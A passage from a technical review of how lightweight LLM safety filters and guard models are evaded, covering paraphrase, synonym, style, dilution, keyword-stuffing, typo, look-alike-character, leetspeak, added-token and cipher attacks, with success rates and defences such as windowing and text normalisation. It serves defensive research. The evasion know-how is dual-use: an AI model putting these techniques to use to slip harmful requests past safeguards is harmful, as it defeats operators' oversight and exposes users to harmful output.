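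Their own rule converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and uses the quartiles to check which way the scores are skewed. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.20. The target is the 75th percentile if a few look much less safe, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. The rule sets a cautious target only when most wordings score low. If the guard passes most wordings of a harmful answer and catches a few, the target moves up, and training makes the guard pass them all.

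In the experiments, training towards the mean did raise scores. The larger guards no longer scored any answer as confidently unsafe, which made them consistent but less safe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers labelled by people, fell slightly with both the mean and the median. With the skewness rule, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. ShieldGemma's accuracy was still below 50%.

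Pinneri and Louizos report that their method reduced variability across paraphrases by about 58%. This corresponds to the average of the three group rates, which fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. That average gives a couple of dozen confidently unsafe answers the same weight as 2,000 safe ones, and training also moves answers from one group to another. Splitting the answers at the threshold gives a more modest result:

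| Guard model | Flagged answers with a paraphrase that passes: before / after | Passed answers with a paraphrase that is flagged: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% / 50.0% | 0.5% / 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% / 36.8% | 1.3% / 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% / 65.4% | 1.5% / 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% / 46.8% | 4.3% / 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% / 35.7% | 1.1% / 1.8% |
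| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% / 33.8% | 0.8% / 3.6% |

On average, the share of flagged answers with a paraphrase that passed fell from 68% to 45%. By the same reconstruction as before, Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 39 answers before training, and 31 of them had a paraphrase that passed. After training, it flagged 87, and 32 had one. The number of answers flagged in every wording therefore rose from 8 to 55, but the number with a paraphrase that passed did not fall. Counting flips in both directions, the number of answers whose verdict depended on the wording rose from 57 to 89.

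After the training, flips became more common even though scores clustered more tightly, because more answers ended up near the threshold. The ambiguous group grew from about 26 answers to 147. Confidently unsafe verdicts became much more reliable, with only 3 of 41 having a paraphrase that passed, compared with 21 of 28 before. The training seems to have made the guard's confidence more informative, which helps an operator who can send ambiguous texts for a closer check.

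Pinneri and Louizos also tried styles that the guards had not seen in training: Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, the guards wrongly flagged 6% to 49% of the confidently safe answers when they were restyled, compared with less than 1% when they were plainly paraphrased. Training cut the average share of confidently unsafe answers that restyling flipped to safe from 48% to 23%, but three of the six guards became more likely to flag restyled answers that were confidently safe.

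Operators can at least measure false alarms of this kind. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) proposes a statistical test that treats paraphrases of a harmless prompt as interchangeable. If that assumption holds, the test guarantees an upper limit on any classifier's false positive rate, without access to the classifier's internals.

### Synonyms against a similarity filter

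The rewrites in that study were not aimed at the guards. An adaptive attacker keeps changing a prompt and checks the filter's response after each change. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of attack on a defence whose first stage resembles an embedding filter. That stage compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and blocks it if the three closest are too similar. A large language model then compares the remaining prompts with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods.

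The experiment started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts written for ChatGLM3-6B, a chat model with weak safety training. GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the similarity fell below the threshold. Of the paraphrased prompts, 232 (16.1%) got past the similarity stage, 48 (3.3%) also got past the language-model stage, and 20 (1.4%) made ChatGLM3 produce the forbidden answer. The last two rates were higher without paraphrasing, when 6.9% of the prompts passed both stages and 4.9% produced the forbidden answer.

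The attack thus appears to have backfired, but the comparison is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare. The synonyms were chosen only to defeat the similarity stage, and nobody checked whether a draft would also pass the language model or still work on ChatGLM3. An attacker could also have sent the original prompts, which worked more often.

The 16.1% is the relevant result for a lightweight filter, which has no language model behind it. Even that figure overstates what the synonyms achieved. The 6.9% of prompts that passed both stages unaltered, about 99, must already have been below the similarity threshold, and most probably still were after rewording. If all of them were, the synonyms got at most 133 of the remaining 1,341 prompts, or about 10%, past the first stage. Between 20 and 204 of the 232 prompts that passed the first stage after rewording would have worked on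 ChatGLM3. The exact number is unknown because the language model blocked 184 of them.

### A style attack on a one-parameter head

HyPE is much closer to the filters in question. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, designed it to screen prompts for image generators. A frozen encoder maps each prompt to a point in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow quickly away from the centre. The head flags every prompt whose point lies more than a distance R from a fixed centre. R is the head's only trained parameter and is fitted to harmless prompts alone.

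HyPE's accuracy comes mostly from its encoder, which its developers had already trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples. On ViSU, a dataset of matched harmless and harmful prompts, HyPE reached an F1 of 0.98. A similar head on CLIP, an ordinary encoder for text and images, reached 0.66, about the same as a filter that flags every prompt.

Maljkovic and colleagues attacked HyPE with language models trained to rewrite text in other styles. The attack queried HyPE and used its verdicts to guide the rewriting, with a setting that controlled how much of the prompt changed. HyPE caught 98% of harmful prompts in ViSU when they were unaltered, 67% when the setting was 0.4 and 58% when it was 0.6. On a set of 56,000 sexual or otherwise explicit prompts, HyPE caught 99% of the unaltered prompts, and the attack succeeded for 27% at 0.4 and 32% at 0.6. On a third set, the attack succeeded for 51%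 and 65% at the same settings, but HyPE missed 34% of those prompts unaltered, so some of the successes may be prompts it would have missed anyway.

Other filters did worse. Latent Guard, which also uses embeddings, went from catching 52% of harmful ViSU prompts to none. The 100% success rate against the Detoxify classifier on the third set is less impressive, because Detoxify had caught only 3% of those prompts before the attack.

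HyPE therefore resisted this attack better than the other methods tested, but at least a third of the harmful ViSU prompts still escaped detection. Maljkovic and colleagues do not report whether the restyled prompts still produced harmful images, so some of those that escaped may not count as full evasions.

Translation instead caused more false positives. HyPE still caught 84% to 90% of harmful ViSU prompts in Spanish, French and Italian, but its precision fell from 0.98 to between 0.73 and 0.78. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, that means it flagged roughly 24% to 33% of the harmless ones, compared with about 2% in English. This would be expected if the head tends to flag prompts unlike the English ones it was trained on.

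### Does escaping the filter weaken the request?

Several of these studies suggest that paraphrasing a prompt to evade a classifier also makes it less effective against the target model. In the GuardrailAgent test, about 71% of the unaltered prompts that passed both stages worked on ChatGLM3, compared with 42% of the paraphrased ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar drop for 91 prompt injections rewritten to get past two fine-tuned detectors. The originals succeeded against their target 38.5% of the time, while the rewrites that worked best against each detector succeeded 15.4% and 19.8% of the time. According to the study, the harmless-looking wording that gets past a detector also weakens the instruction to the target model.

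Maljkovic and colleagues found the same trade-off with a computed attack on HyPE that produced strings of word fragments instead of readable paraphrases. As they gave evasion more weight, the share of harmful prompts that HyPE caught fell from 99% to 12%, but the prompts lost much of their harmful content. They judged that loss from sample prompts and images and did not measure it across the whole set.

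This loss is not a dependable defence. These attacks mostly searched for texts that would pass the filter, and researchers checked only afterwards whether the texts still worked. An attacker can test drafts against both the filter and a copy of the target model, and keep only those that pass the filter and work on the model. Of the 91 rewritten injections in *Confidently Wrong*, 14 still worked in one case and 18 in the other, and a lower average does not make those any less harmful.

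Research on detectors of machine-written text, a different kind of classifier, shows that attackers can pursue evasion and preserved meaning together. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), plain paraphrase kept the meaning but evaded the detector only 3% of the time. A model trained only for evasion succeeded 89.5% of the time, but its texts fell below the study's minimum for preserved meaning. Training for evasion while enforcing that minimum gave the best balance of the methods tested.

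The loss may also be smaller when the reader is a person. An attacker may have to give a chat model fairly direct instructions to get what they want, but a politely worded threat can frighten someone as much as a blunt one.

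## Added text: dilution and keyword stuffing

Unlike paraphrasing, which can weaken a harmful request by replacing its words, adding text leaves the original wording intact. In dilution, the attacker surrounds a harmful text with a larger amount of ordinary text. In keyword stuffing, the attacker adds a few words that the filter strongly associates with texts it should pass. Both can work because the embedding represents the whole text, including the added words.

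### The arithmetic of averaging

Reflex-Guard's encoder, like many others, averages the token vectors h₁, …, hₙ. With a linear head, the score is then

w·e + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)] / n,

which is the average of the scores the head would give to the individual tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +2 each, and the filter blocks anything above 0. Adding 40 tokens that score −1 each brings the score down to (20 × 2 − 40 × 1) / 60 = 0. Ten tokens that score −4 would do the same, which is the idea behind keyword stuffing. In general, cancelling n tokens with an average score of s takes ns/t tokens with an average score of −t, so short requests are the cheapest to hide.

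More filler brings the score closer to −1 but never below it. At Reflex-Guard's threshold of −1.10, no amount of this filler would get the request through, but the filter would also flag the filler on its own. A lower threshold therefore does not solve the problem. Under this arithmetic, adding enough of any text that passes by a clear margin will get any other text past the filter. This also holds for other heads, because the combined embedding lies on the straight line between the request's embedding and the filler's, and more filler moves it towards the filler's.

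Real encoders depart from this arithmetic in several ways. Each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so filler also changes the scores of the original words and may raise them. Reflex-Guard divides the average vector by its length (its norm), so the score is no longer an exact average. Some encoders use the vector of a single token, such as the last, which contains information from the other tokens, instead of an average. An encoder that truncates its input ignores filler beyond its limit, but filler placed before the request can push the request past that limit.

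Dilution also affects models that do not average. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 configurations of guard models, all much larger than the filters discussed here. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. To separate dilution from length, the study also padded texts with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless filler. The share caught fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% with copies.

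In six of these guards, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell only by a factor of three to five when the text grew 128-fold. A plain average would have reduced the passage's weight far more, so a filter that averages may be more vulnerable than these figures suggest. Resistance to dilution also varied widely across the 15 configurations. The detection rate of the largest model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B's fell from 86% to almost zero.

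### Good words in spam

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were linear. They gave each word a weight and added up the weights, without using embeddings. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked two such filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, which derives each weight from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other used logistic regression on the words. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through each filter, using the most effective source of words for that filter.

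| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First words found by testing the filter | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing the filter | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because much spam already contained random words. The attacker had to find words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking. But an attacker who could test the filter needed fewer words to evade logistic regression, because it put very large weights on some words. After it was trained to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words.

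A filter that averages is easier to evade than one that adds up weights. A word with a weight of 0 doesn't change a sum, but a token with w·h = 0 still lengthens the text and so pulls an average score towards the constant b. If b is below the threshold, an attacker can evade the filter by adding enough neutral text.

Retraining was the only remedy that worked for Lowd and Meek. After they added attacked messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, confirmed the benefit but warned that it depends on spammers continuing to use the same words. Retraining can also make a filter misclassify legitimate mail, because it learns to treat innocent words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment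 in which training on padded spam raised the false positive rate.

### Keyword stuffing against a topic filter

*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) is the most direct test of added words on frozen embeddings. It studies a filter for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. The filter should refuse everything off-topic, whether dangerous or merely irrelevant, so that outsiders cannot use the chatbot's paid language model for free. An evasion here is an off-topic question that the filter lets through.

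They trained two heads on each of five encoders, using 86 export-control questions written by an expert and 86 off-topic ones. One head was a linear support vector machine. The other was a centroid rule, which averages only the on-topic embeddings and refuses a question if its cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training questions.

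For the attack, they put one to five export-control terms in front of each off-topic question. They drew the terms at random from 6,582 in a trade association's booklet, so the attack required no knowledge of the filter and no feedback from it. These are the shares of 336 off-topic questions that each filter still refused:

| Encoder | Support vector machine: 1 term / 5 terms | Centroid rule: 1 term / 5 terms |
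|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.2% / 51.5% | 98.5% / 100% |
| bge-m3 | 97.0% / 70.2% | 71.4% / 28.6% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98.2% / 68.5% | 55.1% / 8.9% |
| bert-base-japanese | 96.4% / 64.3% | 71.4% / 58.3% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 89.3% / 56.5% | 78.0% / 19.6% |

With four of the five encoders, the support vector machine refused more questions than the centroid rule at every number of added terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid rule is much more robust, which is true of the fifth and largest encoder, bge-multilingual-gemma2. Averaged over all five encoders, the support vector machine refused 62% of questions with five added terms, compared with 43% for the centroid rule. On a smaller set of 34 questions, the support vector machine did better with three of the five encoders at five terms.

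They explain that keywords can move a question across a learned boundary, whereas the centroid rule measures how far a question is from the core of the topic. But both heads are linear when embeddings have length 1, because requiring a minimum cosine similarity to a fixed vector C is then the same as using a linear head with w = C/‖C‖ and a constant. The heads differ only in the direction of w and the position of the threshold. The support vector machine's direction also depends on off-topic examples, which may be why it usually did better.

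Interpreting the 100% result also requires knowing how often the filter refused genuine export-control questions, which the study does not report. With the largest encoder, the centroid rule went from refusing 331 of the 336 questions to refusing all of them as terms were added. This fits the explanation that extra terms move a question away from the topic's centre. But the rule could also be so strict that it refuses most questions, or it could be reacting to the list of terms itself, because none of the 86 training questions began with one. Putting the same terms in front of genuine questions would help distinguish these explanations.

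The study also doesn't give refusal rates without added terms. With multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the centroid rule let through 45% of questions after one term was added, and some of those might have passed without it. Still, the added words did lower the refusal rate, from 55% with one term to 9% with five. It is unknown whether the chatbot would have answered the stuffed questions, but the added terms left the questions themselves intact.

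Search engines built on embeddings have a similar weakness. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that adding a query's words to unrelated passages can make embedding models rate those passages as relevant. Large language models were generally more robust to this, but adding unrelated sentences to a relevant passage often misled them.

Rzepka and colleagues also translated the 34 questions into English, without adding terms, and gave them to the filters trained on Japanese. The support vector machine refused at least 33 of them with every encoder. The centroid rule refused all 34 with three encoders, 28 with bge-m3 and 27 with sentence-bert-base-ja-en. The researchers take this as evidence that what the filters learned in Japanese carries over to English, but a filter using an encoder built only for Japanese also refused every question. That filter may have refused anything unfamiliar,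 and the study did not test whether English questions about export controls would pass. Unfamiliar text is more likely to get past a filter that blocks only what resembles known harmful examples than one that passes only what resembles known good examples.

### Long prompts and kNNGuard

The activation half of kNNGuard does much worse on long prompts, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Ronchetti tested the filter with two chat models on two tasks, detecting harmful prompts and detecting answers that a source passage does not support. On inputs above 1,000 tokens, the activation half had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.60 across the four combinations of model and task, little better than guessing. On short inputs, its AUC was 0.71 to 0.78 for harmful prompts and 0.99 for unsupported answers.

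Ronchetti gives three causes:

- **Length mismatch.** The stored examples were all short, and a chat model's activations shift as its input grows. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, likewise found that classifiers on activations pick up position, length and formatting.
- **Truncation.** The embedding half read only the first 256 tokens. In the second task the answer came after the passage, so on long inputs the filter never saw the answer it was supposed to check.
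- **Dilution.** The activation half compressed thousands of tokens into the vector of the last one, which can bury a single harmful statement.

For harmful prompts, the repairs worked well. Ronchetti first gave kNNGuard a separate bank of long examples for long prompts. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that building a bank takes less than 10 seconds, so adding one is quick. Ronchetti then replaced the encoder with one that reads up to 32,768 tokens. The last repair was to score the prompt in windows of about 256 tokens and average the two highest scores. The table shows the AUC on long prompts, averaged over the two chat models. Each row includes the repairs in the rows above it.

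| Version | Activation half | Embedding half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Separate bank of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Encoder that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The encoder that ignores everything after the 256th token gave the best combined result, but this would be a poor guide to its performance under attack. In these prompts the harmful content ran throughout, and the first, middle and last 256-token chunks were about equally easy to classify (AUCs of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.81 in one of the two test sets). The opening was therefore representative of the whole prompt. An attacker can change that by filling the first 256 tokens with harmless text and putting the harmful content after them, where the encoder ignores it.

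The repairs did much less for unsupported answers. Matching the length of the examples raised the activation half's AUC on long inputs from 0.556 to 0.607, but using windows lowered it to 0.562. The answer comes at the end, so activations read earlier in the input contain nothing about it. The embedding half was close to chance at every length, even when it could read the whole input, because checking an answer against a passage takes more detail than overall similarity captures.

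### Scoring windows separately

The standard defense against dilution is to split a text into windows, score each one, and use the highest score for the whole text. Filler in one window then cannot lower the score of another. For an embedding filter, the extra computation can be modest. With 256-token windows that overlap by 64 tokens, as in Ronchetti's version, the encoder processes about a third more tokens than in a single pass.

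Jorgensen and colleagues tried an early form of this on spam, splitting each message in half and flagging it if either half looked like spam. They added 500 good words to half the spam messages and set each filter's threshold so 90% of flagged messages were spam. Ordinary logistic regression caught 56.7% of the spam, down from 98.6%, while the split filter caught 67.3%, down from 97.2%. When they scattered the good words through each message instead of adding them at the end, the split filter caught 50.6%, because both halves then contained enough good words to hide the spam.

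Chen and colleagues rechecked long texts that a guard model had passed, using smaller windows of 64 to 512 words. This raised the average F1 of six guards on their synthetic test from 65% to 82%. For PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, F1 fell slightly on two other tests. Rechecking could only add flags, so the fall must have come from additional false positives.

More windows mean more chances of a false alarm. If each window of a harmless text has a 1% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, a text with twenty windows has an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰). Neighbouring windows share a topic and a style, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the true figure lower. To guarantee 1% for the whole text under independence, the operator would have to cut the rate per window to about 0.05%, and the stricter threshold would miss more harmful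 windows. Averaging the two highest scores, as Ronchetti did, reduces the effect of a single stray window. On long harmful prompts, the activation half had a slightly higher AUC with this average than with the highest score alone (0.828 against 0.815).

Windows also have to be short enough for the harmful passage to outweigh the filler in one of them. In the averaging example, a 256-token window could hold all 20 harmful tokens and still pass the filter, because the other 236 tokens would bring its score down to (40 − 236) / 256 = −0.77. Harmful tokens must make up more than a third of a window for it to score above 0, so a window holding all 20 must be shorter than 60 tokens. Cutting the same 5,120-token text into windows of about that size gives at least 86 of them, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises to about 58%. An attacker can still keep every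 window from scoring above 0 by mixing two filler tokens with every harmful one, although a reader must still be able to pick out the request.

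## Misspelt, disguised and substituted words

Instead of padding a message, an attacker can alter the few words that give it away. Character edits, such as typos, change a word's spelling but leave it recognisable. Look-alike substitution swaps a letter for one from another alphabet that looks the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Synonym substitution replaces a word with one of similar meaning. A related attack keeps the original words and adds one or two meaningless tokens, chosen by a computer search for their effect on the classifier.

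### How a misspelling changes the embedding

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed list of common words and word pieces. It might keep "umbrella" whole but split the misspelling "umbrela" into "um", "bre" and "la". A reader still recognizes the word, but the encoder receives three fragments that mostly occur in other words. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) points out that changing a letter's case usually has much less effect, because the word typically remains a single token.

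Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens a small edit changes with five kinds of tokenizer. Replacing one character changed about three tokens (2.7 to 3.7), while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They then tested nine frozen public encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by checking how well the similarity of two embeddings matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. The encoders kept 87% to 89% of their normal score when 10% of words were deleted at random, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced at random.

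Part of this gap arises because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵). Tokenization explains only part of the remaining damage. Tao and colleagues trained three ordinary encoders and one that reads single characters, so a typo cannot change how it splits a word. With 10% of characters replaced, the single-character encoder kept 70% of its score, while the ordinary ones kept 53% on average. On these figures, splitting accounts for a little over a third of the ordinary encoders' loss. The noise was random, whereas an attacker would choose which words to misspell.

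*Latent Undertow* comes closest to testing small edits against a simple head on a frozen model, although its heads read a chat model's activations instead of an embedding. At a false positive rate of 1%, a linear head caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before editing and 85.4% after an average of 3.3 character edits per message, including typos and wrong punctuation. The AUC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the drop in detection.

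That head read only the last token, and several of the edits were close to it. A head that averaged the last 16 tokens lost less than one percentage point. But when *Latent Undertow* put a typo in every second word, the same averaging head lost 4.5 points, and a small neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8. So averaging dilutes a single typo but protects much less against typos throughout a text.

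Look-alike and invisible characters also change the tokens, but they can make a text look more suspicious to a classifier as well as less. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) inserted invisible characters into texts and ran them through nine detectors of machine-written text. One fine-tuned classifier went from catching 23% of the machine-written texts to catching none. Another detector, which measures how predictable the words are, flagged 98% of the human-written texts, up from about 1%.

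### Synonyms since TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds the words that most affect a classifier's score and swaps them for near-synonyms until the verdict changes. The researchers tested it on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify reviews and news. Across five datasets, changing 6–22% of the words cut BERT's accuracy from 86–98% to 7–19%. The attack relied on access to the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts, and it took an average of 166 to 4,403 queries per text, depending on the dataset.

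Later researchers questioned whether the altered texts kept their original meaning. Jin and colleagues had asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed, and recommends asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues examined four word-substitution methods and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers rated how well such texts preserved meaning at an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

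TextFooler uses a sentence encoder to check automatically whether altered texts keep their meaning. The altered texts it produced for BERT had average cosine similarities to the originals of 0.57 to 0.86. For unit-length embeddings, these correspond to shifts of 0.53 to 0.93, well above the margin of 0.3 in the earlier example. Shifts that large could easily move a text across a filter's boundary, but many of the altered texts would no longer carry the original message, so they would not count as evasions.

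Some classifiers resist these attacks much better. Hauser and colleagues cut the success rate below 5% by training on similar examples and adding a processing step. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports that TextFooler succeeded only 6% of the time against a new detector of harmful chat dialogue.

Synonyms remain effective against other classifiers. Shill and Nandi tested texts in which synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the share of machine-written texts caught by Binoculars, a detector based on word probabilities, fell from 74% to 30%. At the same threshold, the share caught by two fine-tuned classifiers fell from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. Shill and Nandi nevertheless describe these two classifiers as nearly unaffected, and the AUC of each did fall by less than 0.03.

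### Fifteen guard models

Bassani and Sanchez tested altered words on models that judge safety: 13 guard models and two versions of the chat model Mistral 7B, one of them with a guard model's instructions. None is a frozen encoder with a simple head. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts from an existing test suite and 100 safe prompts.

They made five versions of each prompt with one typo in each keyword, and six versions with the keywords disguised. One disguise was leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. They wrote euphemisms by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. They also used an optimisation method to find a single token that would make a guard pass the prompt. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts missed. For typos and disguises, a prompt counts as missed if any of its versions passed.

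| Model | Unaltered | Best typo | Best disguise | Euphemism | One added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 7.1% | 31.3% | 41.5% | 30.5% | 44.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 61% |
| Granite Guardian 3, 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 41% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 1% | 1% | 7% | 9% | 8% |

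Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded of these guards, missed 1 of 100 unsafe prompts when they were unaltered and 20 when an attacker could pick the most effective typo for each prompt. Any single kind of typo got only 6 to 13 prompts past it, so much of the effect comes from having several attempts. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% miss rate is about 13% to 29%.

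The 44.5% for a single added token includes the prompts that the guards would have missed anyway, which averaged 7.1%. With four added tokens, every guard missed at least 81% of the prompts. When the attacker could choose the best of three ciphers, 12 of the 15 models missed every unsafe prompt. Bassani and Sanchez did not test whether a chat model would still have answered the altered prompts, so these rates of passing the guard may overstate successful evasion.

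Lightweight filters share the tokenization problem, because most text encoders also split words into pieces. The nearest direct evidence is that AUC fell when Li and colleagues disguised queries in leetspeak. The percentages in the table do not apply to lightweight filters, because a guard model can learn about disguises during fine-tuning, whereas a head trained on ordinary text can use only what the frozen encoder preserves. The added tokens are even less transferable, because the optimisation exploited the parameters of particular guards.

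### Resistance that comes from flagging everything

The four Granite Guardian models in the study seem to resist disguised words almost completely, but the safe prompts show that some of this resistance is an illusion. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts missed and of safe prompts wrongly flagged, for leetspeak and for keywords with a space between every letter:

| Model | Leetspeak: missed / wrongly flagged | Spaced letters: missed / wrongly flagged |
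|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3, 2B | 0% / 99% | 0% / 21% |
| Granite Guardian 3, 8B | 0% / 92% | 0% / 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 1% / 92% | 2% / 4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0% / 92% | 1% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 10% / 21% | 3% / 0% |

The Granite models flagged nearly every prompt written in leetspeak, so their verdicts were almost useless for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B missed more unsafe prompts but was much better at telling the two apart. With spaced letters, three of the Granite models caught nearly every unsafe prompt and passed nearly every safe one, which looks like real robustness. A test on unsafe prompts alone could not have distinguished this result from the one for leetspeak.

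An operator might accept blocking all leetspeak, since few people need it for an honest request. Blocking misspelt prompts is harder to justify because ordinary users make typos. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 40% to 62% of safe prompts with misspelt keywords, and the other three flagged 7% to 27%. *Latent Undertow* cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to chat models contain typos or grammatical errors, although most of those inputs won't have a typo in every keyword.

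The Granite models also appeared to recognise a known jailbreak template, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. They missed at most 2% of the unsafe prompts that used it, but Granite Guardian 3 2B also flagged every safe prompt that did. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the template but kept its logic. When the attacker could choose the best of five scenes, Granite Guardian 3 2B missed 98% of the unsafe prompts and the other three Granite models missed 29% to 52%. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included the original template or something similar.

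*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) found a similar trade-off in Russian. It compared 15 guards on a set of ordinary requests and a set altered by changes such as transliteration and inserted symbols. Twelve guards missed a larger share of the harmful requests in the altered set. The three Llama Guard models missed a smaller share but flagged more harmless requests. For Llama Guard 4, the share of harmful requests missed fell from 38% to 16%, while the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 7% to 24%. The two test sets contained different mixes of prompts, which may explain part of the change.

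### Cleaning the text before classifying it

A filter can undo some disguises before the text reaches the tokenizer. Text normalisation removes invisible characters and converts variant characters to a standard form, while spelling repair is meant to recover the intended words. Both suit frozen encoders because neither changes the model. Tao and colleagues expect character-level cleaning to help embedding systems most, because these systems tolerate missing words much better than damaged ones.

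The usual Unicode normalisation standard, NFKC, is not enough to undo look-alike substitutions, because it treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a look-alike attack on a detector of machine-written text succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC. A filter also needs a table that maps each look-alike to the letter it imitates.

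Shill and Nandi combined a table of 47 look-alike characters with Unicode normalisation (NFKC) and the removal of invisible characters. For texts containing invisible characters, this restored the exact original text in 97% of cases, and every detector returned to its normal performance. For look-alikes, detection recovered to 86–104% of its usual level. The cleaning did not help with synonyms, because a synonym is an ordinary word that contains no trace of the word it replaced.

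Unicode's full list, a larger table with 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters, removed 98% of the substituted characters, compared with 62% for the short table. But it also altered 15% of the clean documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors then flagged more human-written texts. One cause is that the larger table can turn a capital I into a lowercase L. An operator should therefore choose a table for the languages that the filter handles and measure its effect on ordinary text.

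Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested broader cleaning on a Polish safety classifier that puts a linear head on a 124-million-parameter encoder. They fine-tuned the encoder rather than freezing it. Their cleaner also rejoined spaced letters, removed repeated ones and reversed leetspeak. Across six disguises, it raised the average F1 from 0.405 to 0.473, close to the 0.496 on unaltered prompts. But they built the cleaner to reverse disguises that they also generated, and they warn that the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. All 520 test prompts were harmful, so the test did not measure how often cleaning makes the classifier flag harmless text.

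Cleaning also doesn't stop other attacks. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a sanitiser cut the success rate of Unicode tricks against one model from 36.2% to 2.3%, but descriptions and decoys still worked about 13% of the time, and the success rate of floods of text rose from 27.5% to 32.7%.

The effect of cleaning can also depend on which texts an operator cleans. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, found that cleaning new texts helped, but cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples the classifier could have learned from.

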